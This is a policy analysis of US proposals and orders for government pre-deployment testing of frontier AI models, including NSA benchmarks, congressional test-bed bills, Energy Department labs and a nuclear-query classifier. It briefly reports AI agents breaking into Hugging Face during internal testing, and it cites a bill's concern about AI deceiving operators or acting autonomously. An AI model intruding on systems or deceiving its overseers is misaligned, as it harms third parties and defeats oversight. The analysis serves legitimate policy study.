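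The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order and found only two notable differences. The signed order cut the maximum period from 90 days to 30, although some in industry had pushed for 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation, which in the draft went directly to the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the technology industry. The government would still set the standard for a covered model and help pick the partners, and companies would still fear that a voluntary system might become mandatory. In his view, Sacks had delayed the order, but the version signed was practically the same.

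Cooksey may be underrating how much the shorter testing period matters, at least for the testers. More time would probably bring out more of a model's abilities, as testers warned in their 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month is enough for a serious test of a model's hacking skills, especially if the benchmark already exists, but losing the other 60 days will hamper testers who need to build new tasks for an unfamiliar ability.

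### The case for voluntary review

Supporters of the order mostly emphasize speed. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because it would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Developers still have much to do in the last month before a launch, and the government can test a model while they do it. A 90-day review would more often have delayed a finished product while competitors released theirs.

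National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made a broader argument at a security conference in August. He said AI is moving so fast that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it completed its own process, and that it would "strangle" growth in the meantime. He wanted a flexible structure in which the government and the companies could exchange information and respond quickly to problems, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. This is a good argument against writing a fixed technical threshold into a statute, but a weaker one for letting companies decline testing. The order already allows officials to revise the benchmark without a public rulemaking, and they could do so just as easily if testing were compulsory.

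The argument from cooperation bears more directly on consent. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that each side has something the other lacks. The government can see foreign threats and has access to classified systems, while the companies understand their models and know how to test them, as IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* quotes him. A useful test does depend on the developer's help, from removing safeguards to advising on tools and prompts. A company that was forced to submit a model could meet the letter of the law and volunteer none of this. (A company that agrees to testing can also hold back, of course, and under the order nobody can make it do otherwise.)

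Both arguments stem from a fear of licensing, which the supporters consider far more burdensome than a voluntary one-month period. BGR called the arrangement a workable starting point, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described the order as an important step. Lehane added that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions with broad input, which fits awkwardly with a benchmark that only people with security clearances may see.

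### A secret threshold set by the agency that applies it

Classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she objects to how much else becomes secret with it. The public will not learn how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently, and a developer's own staff may not either if they lack clearances. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs on Congress's behalf.

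The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and that the criteria never went through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. A developer can ask, but only once the model is in development, when it has probably already spent heavily on it. Foreign developers have a further worry, since they would be handing their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

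Keeping the threshold secret needs a separate justification from keeping the test questions secret. Officials could describe the threshold in general terms, for instance by saying that a covered model can break into a defended corporate network without human help. That would reveal much less than the questions would, and it would let companies plan. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could meet much of this objection without amending the order.

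The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, makes a related complaint that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, since they have secure facilities and cleared staff and don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

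These centers would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the ones Liu names already work under Defense Department contracts. They could identify a badly designed test, but they seem less likely to resist pressure from the department over a particular company's model.

The NSA also has its own interest in the outcome. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agency is already using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants the best hacking tools has a reason to want early access to them, whatever it concludes about their danger. Its measurements may still be accurate, but this interest strengthens the case for having someone else review them.

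### Whether a developer can refuse

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued on the day of the signing that only half of the process was voluntary. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA could designate a model using a benchmark that the developer can't see or contest, and customers or regulators might then treat the label as a warning. His point is strongest for models already on the market, which the NSA can test as any customer could. The order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, so a developer that withholds its model until launch will usually prevent it from being benchmarked before then.

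Developers that refuse access may still face informal pressure, according to Ropes & Gray, which expects that participation could become the standard by which others judge a company's care if most large developers take part. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in selecting partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

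Anthropic was in such a conflict. After the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was about military use, not testing, so it doesn't show that the administration would punish a company for declining a review. But it does show other developers that a dispute with the department can hurt their business and that the courts may offer some protection.

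The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, three days after the order, added to the pressure. It covers the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes its aims as speeding up that use and protecting frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Defense One reports that the memorandum directs agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, give national security staff the most advanced models without delay, and buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

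The memorandum also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It is uncertain whether declining a voluntary review could count as part of such a pattern, so a company with large government contracts might be reluctant to decline one. A developer with no federal business faces a much weaker threat and can refuse more easily.

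An analysis from Fudan University (2026) notes that NSPM-11 also rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum of October 2024. This ended the memorandum's division of testing among three departments, and the June order covers only the cyber part of that testing.

### What the administration has put in place

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not released the document, so outsiders cannot confirm this. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. The official said that being unclassified didn't mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone."

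Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework. According to Semafor, they and Meta had still not seen the details of the final version on the morning of August 4, when the White House was due to brief companies on it. The meetings that day also included Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of participants, and agreeing at a staff-level meeting is not the same as handing over a model.

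Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Several kinds of officials would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

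Testing a nearly finished model produces results that apply to what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem and can't prevent harm that occurs before the test. OpenAI was still testing its models internally when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so a review in the final month before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

One reported term might reduce that risk. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would have to restrict internal use of its newest model for up to a month, a restriction Sacks doesn't address in his argument about release dates. The sentence could also refer to government employees, and the question can't be settled without the text.

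The framework's largest gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. According to Axios, the framework excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release. On the same day, Cairncross told the security conference that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI.

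The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall it, so a review could keep it from attackers only before release. Even without the exclusion, the leading Chinese open models would escape review before release, since their developers are unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, though the agency can download and test them once they are public. The reasons for excluding American open models seem to be commercial and strategic, but Nolan reports that some smaller companies fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

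Critics with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Representative Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian control, said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. No reported term makes it a licensing regime in the legal sense, but a company that believes it cannot safely refuse the review will treat it as a requirement. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

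Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, gave the clearest public account of the agency's intentions when he told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations with frontier developers were under way. His goal goes well beyond the order, which concerns only models above a threshold. Defense One notes that "access" can range from using a model through the company's own service to running a copy inside a government network. Kosiba didn't name the companies or say whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the program was fully operating. None of these accounts identifies a developer that has submitted a model under the framework, refused to do so or delayed a release because of it.

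The administration's next agreement with the industry, unlike the order, concerns how companies police themselves. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An outside auditor could examine matters the order doesn't cover, such as how a developer contains its models during training. But the company hires the auditor, and a private firm would not ordinarily have access to the NSA's classified benchmark.

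## The NSA's AI Security Center in intelligence and defense bills

The June order gave the NSA's director a role that a later president could revoke with another order. The agency's AI Security Center has a firmer basis because Congress wrote it into law in December 2024. In each of the last three years, the Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed that the center host research on private companies' models with the companies' consent. Congress left that proposal out of the final laws in the first two years, and nothing it enacted in those years requires a developer to hand over a model.

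### The test bed that Congress left out twice

The NSA set up its AI Security Center on its own in 2023. In June 2024 the Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2025 proposed to establish it by statute, inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI legislation, reproduces the clause. The center's first function would have been "making available a research test bed" to academic and private-sector researchers at a subsidized price. A test bed here is a secure facility where outsiders can experiment on systems they might not otherwise get to use. Researchers could work there on companies' proprietary models, but only "with the consent of the vendors of the models."

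The NSA would run the facility, a company such as OpenAI would supply a model, and independent researchers, such as a university team, would try to break it. The NSA's director could restrict what the researchers published only as needed to protect classified information or the company's proprietary information. The director would also have to create ways to give independent researchers access to models that companies had volunteered, "including potential contractual incentives." Other federal agencies could use the test bed if they covered its costs. The draft also required the center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

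The final law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, omitted most of this, including the test bed, the contractual incentives and the link to the AI Safety Institute. It gave the director 90 days to establish a center that already existed, and assigned it two specific functions. The first is to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence," meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or manipulating it to compromise it. An example would be questioning a military chatbot until it repeats secret material from its training data. The second is to promote secure ways of adopting AI among the defense industry and the managers of national security systems.

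Section 6504 also lets the center perform "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate." The NSA could therefore probably build the test bed without a new law, if companies cooperated and the agency found the money. But this clause only widens what the director may assign to the center's staff, and gives the director no power over companies.

From December 2027, three years after enactment, the director may close the center without congressional approval. The director need only give the intelligence committees a report at least six months beforehand explaining the decision.

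The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence tried again in July 2025. Section 607 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have added the test bed to the existing statute in nearly the same words, including the requirement that vendors consent. The main change was the source of computing power. The 2024 draft had relied on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had since revoked. The new draft directed the NSA to work with the Energy Department and use the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a program that supplies researchers with computing. Congress amended the center's statute that year, but the paragraph it added was about protecting AI from theft.

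### The Readiness Act and section 6601

A House bill had proposed a theft-protection role a month earlier. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) on June 11 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. One of the Democrats, Gottheimer, later sponsored the bill for mandatory NSA review.

The Readiness Act would have required the center to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending advanced AI from theft by foreign governments and other well-resourced actors. The playbook would have covered any AI that the center's director judged would pose a grave national security threat if stolen. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear matters, cyber offense, persuasion and self-improvement. Testers look for several of these abilities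 before a model is released, but the center would not have tested for them. The director was to "engage with prominent AI developers and researchers" by reviewing companies' safety frameworks, interviewing experts, hosting roundtables and visiting facilities. Companies would not have been legally required to answer questions or admit visitors.

The most ambitious part of the playbook was a study in which the NSA was to identify which levels of security, "if any," would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI, and to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. The bill contains no enforcement power, though readers could easily take the study for a first step toward regulation or even nationalization. The sponsors added a disclaimer that the instruction to identify those levels did not authorize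 or require "any regulatory or enforcement action," but it covers only that instruction.

In January 2026 the database still classed the bill as proposed, according to ETO AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*. By then Congress had enacted a much shorter provision on the same subject. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) gives December 18, 2025, as the date of enactment. Under section 6601 the NSA's director "shall" identify three things:

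- weaknesses in advanced AI that a foreign government could use to steal or sabotage it;
- parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary's own AI program or let it compromise American systems;
- strategies for protecting AI against foreign cyber threats, detecting them and recovering from them.

The director also "shall publish" the resulting guidance, but may classify it and has no deadline. The Readiness Act would have required a final report within 270 days, with a public version. The study of a government-run AI project has also been dropped.

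Under section 6601, the director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, researchers and other agencies on "artificial intelligence model safety and security" while developing the guidance, and may supply them with computing resources. Of the enacted provisions on the center, this one comes closest to the testing of commercial models. The wording seems broad enough for the NSA and a developer to test together, on NSA computers, whether someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards. Neither the director nor the developer would have to take part in such a test.

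Testing before release and protection from theft also depend on each other. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights during development, it can run the model without any of the safeguards that testers later recommend. Section 6601 could reduce that risk, but only if developers follow the voluntary guidance.

### Rules for what agencies use

Sections 6602 and 6603 also deal with AI testing, but they apply to the intelligence agencies' own use of AI and don't set testing rules for developers. Like section 6601, they are in the intelligence authorization act, which is Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

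Section 6602 requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to find AI systems that one agency already uses and others could adopt without significant modification, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. It also requires agency heads to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*). The criteria include safety, fairness and lawfulness.

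Section 6603 covers publicly available models, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, when an agency hosts them on classified systems. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the intelligence community's chief AI officer "shall establish standards for testing" in proportion to risk. The officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can evaluate models "prior to acquisition."

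This differs from pre-deployment testing because it takes place before an agency acquires a model, which may be after the model's public release. If the CIA wanted to run a commercial chatbot on a classified network, for example, it would evaluate the chatbot before buying it, but the developer might have been selling the same model to the public for a year. If the model did badly, the developer would lose one customer but could keep selling to everyone else. Section 6603 also provides that its new rules do not affect any agency outside the intelligence community or authorize officials to direct a vendor to alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint.

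Congress weakened one part of these requirements before enacting them. The Senate committee's draft of July 2025 would have set higher performance standards for high-impact uses, including any task whose output might feed into a lethal application, and it listed targeting among the uses to benchmark. The enacted section 6603 omits both provisions and calls for standards "in proportion to risk," which leaves the chief AI officer to decide how much more demanding the tests for military uses should be. Tech Policy Press calls the resulting framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance.

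The law also regulates AI through defense purchasing. Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI* that Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. Lawfare notes that the resulting standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Section 1532 limits which AI systems the department may use or acquire, according to the Congressional Research Service.

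None of these enacted clauses binds a developer that has no government contract. Section 1513 might still affect such a developer if a defense contractor wanted to build the developer's model into a military product, because the contractor would probably pass on the security requirements. But the requirements would then come from a customer, and the developer could turn down the sale.

### Section 704 of the fiscal 2027 bill

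On May 20, 2026, two weeks before Trump signed his order, the Senate committee proposed the test bed a third time. Section 704 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, is the first version to mention "pre-deployment testing." The text is slightly garbled (it provides for testing "of to proprietary third-party models"), but it clearly would give researchers access to a company's model only with that company's consent.

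Private and academic researchers would do the testing at the NSA's facility, whereas the agency itself runs the executive order's classified benchmark. Other federal agencies could again use the facility by paying their share of the costs, so CAISI could in principle run its own tests there.

Section 704 would require the NSA to make the test bed available to researchers, adding this to the statute's list of what the center's functions "shall be." Companies would not have to supply models, and they would have no right to have their models tested, since the text promises the facility to researchers. On the scale from consent to approval, this is closest to an offer, though a company that accepted would be supplying its model to a program designed for researchers.

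The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) describes section 704 as directing the center to provide a test bed for security research, "including pre-deployment testing of AI models." This summary doesn't mention consent, so it could mislead a reader on that point.

This version drops the contractual incentives that the two earlier drafts offered developers. Instead, the director "shall share relevant guidance" based on the testing, to inform "voluntary vendor actions." The guidance would cover threats to the models themselves and the ways foreign actors might use them for hacking campaigns, weapons design or surveillance. This is wider than the order's cyber benchmark, because weapons design could include biological and nuclear weapons. But the misuse clause covers only foreign actors, so the director would have no duty to advise a developer about,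 for example, an American extremist trying to make a pathogen.

The offer would probably appeal to a company that worries about foreign spies, because few outside advisers know as much about how they work. But the NSA has reasons to keep some flaws secret. When the government discovers a weakness in commercial software, agencies use an internal review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence work. Section 710 of the same bill would have the NSA's director evaluate whether that process is sufficient for identifying AI vulnerabilities. The phrase "relevant guidance" is loose enough that a developer could not be sure of hearing about every weakness found in its model.

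**Protection for secrets.** Section 704 protects a company's secrets mainly through the terms that researchers must accept. As in 2024, the director could limit publication only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. This favors openness more than the confidentiality rules in H.R. 9363 do. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts confidential business information, but Section 704 adds no new exemption, no limit on regulators' use of the results and no penalty for a researcher who leaks. A developer lending an unreleased model would therefore be wise to insist on a contract.

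The committee wrote stronger protections for a different program. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot in which the center shares intelligence about foreign threats with frontier developers. Anything a company shares with the government "pursuant to this section" would be exempt from federal, state and tribal disclosure laws and would keep any trade-secret protection it has. The exemption would not cover the test bed because it is limited to "this section," but a single cross-reference could extend it.

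The pilot would also come with several rules about fairness:

- The director could not choose participants in a way that gives one company a competitive advantage over another.
- The director could not exclude a company because of its political or ideological viewpoints, a rule that might matter to Anthropic after its dispute with the Defense Department.
- Taking part would not count as government approval of a company's products.
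- The program could not set standards, or even best practices, for developing or deploying AI.

A company that joined could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity and could not share it without permission. These limits would legally bind even a developer with no government contract, but only once it chose to take part. They would protect the government's secrets rather than govern access to the developer's model.

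Section 709 of the bill could also delay developers' exports. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president a risk analysis at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants an export license for AI technology, including any model weights of US origin. If the licenses that Commerce required for Anthropic's models in June covered weights, a rule like this could have added about three months to the wait without involving any test of the models.

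The drafters seem to have written section 704 in haste, copying parts of it from their older bills. It would insert the test bed as paragraph (3) of the center's list of functions, where section 6601 has already put the guidance on theft. The statute would end up with two paragraphs numbered (4), and the cross-references in the guidance provision would lead to the test bed instead. Section 704 also directs the NSA to use the resources provided under Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked and which the committee had avoided citing in 2025. Lawyers could fix all this quickly, but the second error leaves it unclear where the NSA would get the computing, since testing a frontier model takes a lot of it and the bill names no working source. Any money for the test bed would be in the bill's classified schedule, so the public can't tell how much the committee intended to spend.

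### The Harrigan amendment

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed adding a long section on advanced AI to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), concerns the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the Defense Department's adoption of AI. It would give the NSA's AI Security Center no new functions, and it mentions the NSA only as one of several agencies that would share classified reporting on foreign AI programs.

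Under the amendment, the officer would run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative." The amendment defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that match or exceed human experts across many domains, and its listed examples closely resemble those in the Readiness Act. The office would review developers' safety frameworks, run war games and plan how the department would coordinate with AI companies in a crisis. It would also study whether the department should build AGI itself in a secure environment, much as the NSA would have done under the Readiness Act. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time at leading AI companies and research laboratories to keep their skills current. These duties would probably make the Pentagon better at judging tests run by others, but they would not give it the right to test a private model.

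Two of the proposed studies could lead to binding requirements for developers, though Congress would have to pass another law to impose them. In one, the office would identify gaps in the department's "authorities," which might include its lack of any power to demand a model. In the other, it would develop an approach to limiting the spread of the most dangerous systems, possibly modeled on the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the category of nuclear secrets that can cover privately produced information.

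### Where the fiscal 2027 proposals stand

The Senate committee's report of August 5, 2026, recommended that S. 4615 pass with the test bed still in it. That recommendation precedes any vote of the full Senate and negotiations with the House. The Harrigan text is at an even earlier stage, since it is an amendment as submitted by its sponsor, which the House has not necessarily adopted. Neither document shows what a final fiscal 2027 law will contain. The center's history is a reason not to assume that the Senate's version will prevail.

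| Text | What the NSA must or may do | Access to private models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill for fiscal 2025, section 505 | Must offer a test bed | With the vendor's consent | Congress dropped the test bed |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 6504 | Must write guidance and promote secure adoption | None | Law since December 2024 |
| Readiness Act (2025) | Must write a security playbook | None; interviews and visits only | Still only proposed in January 2026 |
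| Senate bill for fiscal 2026, section 607 | Must offer a test bed | With the vendor's consent | Congress dropped the test bed |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 6601 | Must publish guidance; may collaborate | Voluntary collaboration only | Law since December 2025 |
| S. 4615 for fiscal 2027, section 704 | Must offer a test bed for pre-deployment testing | With the vendor's consent | Committee recommended passage, August 2026 |

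In every row, the requirement applies to the NSA. Even if Congress enacted section 704 as the committee wrote it, Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse to lend a model and release it the next day. To change that, Congress would have to require developers to cooperate and penalize those that refuse, as Gottheimer's American AI Security Act tries to do.

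## Bills for voluntary testing at Energy Department laboratories

Other proposals would place the testing in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. Like the NSA bills, they would leave developers free to refuse. A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make an Energy Department program compulsory. Congress has enacted none of these bills, but the department can already work with willing companies, as the NNSA has done with Anthropic.

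### Why Congress looks to the laboratories

The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in a 2024 Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*. They also have some of the country's most powerful supercomputers, and the NNSA runs classified computing systems to maintain the nuclear stockpile. A laboratory that received a model's weights could therefore run the whole test in secret.

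The laboratories' staff can also judge the models' answers. Much of what they know about weapon design is Restricted Data, which the Energy Department controls, so a private auditor is not allowed to hold it without the right clearance.

A summary from Sen. Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, describes the department as the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. This overstates what testing requires, because the testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 used the model through an interface and did not have to run it themselves. The department's computers matter most when the government wants to hold a model's weights, and its expertise is most useful for testing related to nuclear weapons.

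### What the NNSA and Anthropic produced

In April 2024 the NNSA and Anthropic began the work that led to Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which is based on the NNSA's list of warning signs. Anthropic's account gives accuracy figures for the classifier but no figures on what the NNSA's testers obtained from the models.

To test the classifier, Anthropic took examples from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

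Anthropic reports that 96.2% of the labels were correct. The classifier raised no false alarms, so all of its errors came from the 5.2% of weapons queries that it missed. If *p* is the share of prompts that were weapons queries, then 0.052 × *p* = 0.038, and *p* is about 0.73. Only about 80 of the 300 or so prompts were therefore harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could plausibly raise no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts.

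That is a serious limit, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones in real use, and even a 1% false-alarm rate could make the real warnings hard to find. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures may overstate how well the classifier works.

Anthropic has since run the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations about Middle East news, but a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

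The company said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. All of this happened by agreement, without a new statute. A law could still make the work less dependent on one partnership by giving the department a lasting program and directing it to serve other companies.

### The TEST AI Act

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act in October 2023 with senators from both parties. Its original text appears, struck through, in the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023). NIST would have coordinated with the Energy Department to set up testbeds, including a classified one if necessary. The testbeds would have been used to examine how people might misuse AI, particularly to spread weapons of mass destruction,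 and to support federal oversight of AI, including its commercial uses.

The Senate Commerce Committee replaced that text in 2024. Under the new version, NIST and the Energy Department would run a pilot program of red-teaming and "blue-teaming", which means finding weaknesses in a system and advising its owner on how to fix them. The committee kept the option of a classified testbed and the concern about weapons, but removed the references to overseeing commercial AI. The program's "primary focus" would be systems that federal agencies use or are considering.

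Those systems could include a commercial chatbot, and the word "primary" allows for others. But the bill did not empower either agency to demand a model, so they would have needed the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one. The agencies would have reported to Congress on how well the pilot was working, starting no later than its third year. The bill had no rule on who could see the results for a particular model.

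The bill authorized no money, and the pilot would have ended seven years after enactment. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on December 17, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

Luján tried again in May 2025 with a narrower bill. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have NIST lead the pilot, in coordination with the Energy Department, and focus it on measurement standards for AI that federal agencies use, covering issues such as reliability, privacy, bias and data leaks. It omits the 2024 bill's references to red-teaming, classified testbeds and weapons. It also defines a testbed as a place for "transparent" testing, a word that was not in the 2024 text and fits poorly with secret tests.

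Reviewers from government, industry and universities would see the results. This is more outside scrutiny than the earlier version offered, but the tests have much less to do with national security. NIST would have only about three months to develop the testbeds if every earlier step took all the time the bill allows. The bill authorizes no money, and it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup (*TEST AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

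### The Department of Energy AI Act

In July 2024 Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate energy committee, proposed a far larger program. His bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The program was mostly for building AI. The department would have gathered training data, bought computers and developed "best-in-class AI foundation models" for science and national security.

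The same program included a component for evaluating and reducing AI risks. The Energy Secretary would have drawn up a list of dangers after consulting the Commerce Secretary, the NSA's director and several other security officials. The bill specified some of them, including AI's potential to generate classified information, help make a weapon of mass destruction or write serious malware. Others, such as a system deceiving its operator or acting on its own in ways people didn't intend, went well beyond the NSA's later cyber benchmark.

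The risk component applied to AI systems in general, so the department could have tested commercial models, but, as under the TEST AI Act, it could not have required companies to provide them. The bill would have required the department to seek partnerships with private companies and to protect their information under existing law. The department would have reported its findings and spending to Congress every year.

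The risk component had no guaranteed share of the $2.4 billion. The bill required at least $30 million a year for each of at least eight new research centers, or at least $240 million a year. It also required at least a tenth of the total to go to education and training, which would have been another $240 million if Congress appropriated the full sum. The secretary could have met both requirements while spending almost nothing on testing.

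The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The NDAA was one of the last chances to pass AI legislation in 2024. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer also worked on a package of AI measures to attach to a must-pass bill. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reports that the package never came together and that the final NDAA included few of the AI measures lawmakers wanted.

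### The testbed in the Great American AI Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published the latest version of the idea in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), his June discussion draft with Trahan. Section 401 would give the Energy Department and NIST a year to set up a joint testbed program in coordination with the National Science Foundation.

The idea probably came from the Senate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that some of the draft's text comes from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026. An earlier version of that bill included testbeds run by the same agencies and the private sector, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

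The draft brings back the national-security tests that Luján's 2025 bill left out. The agencies would have to prioritize security weaknesses, including those related to autonomous hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They could use classified testbeds at the laboratories where necessary. They would also have to consider how their tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a test built for chatbots could miss the danger from a model that can't hold a conversation but might help someone design a pathogen.

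The draft is also much clearer that testing requires a company's consent. The agencies would have to give companies that sell foundation models (large general-purpose models) "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them. Makers of AI agents and robots built on such models would get the same opportunity. Any of these companies could decline without penalty.

A company that accepted could decide which of its information was confidential. That information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and only the company and the program's personnel could see it. The public and other agencies could receive aggregated information with identifying details removed. Read literally, the draft would stop the program's staff from passing a company's confidential files to the NSA or the White House, even if the files showed that its unreleased model could help design a working nuclear device. As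 in H.R. 9363, it is unclear whether the protection covers the government's own test results.

The testbed provisions authorize no money, and the $100 million a year elsewhere in the draft is for CAISI. Under section 402, NIST would have to reimburse the Energy Department for the use of its laboratories unless the Commerce Secretary waived the payment. This waiver power is likely to cause friction, since it would let the Commerce Department decide that the Energy Department should bear the cost.

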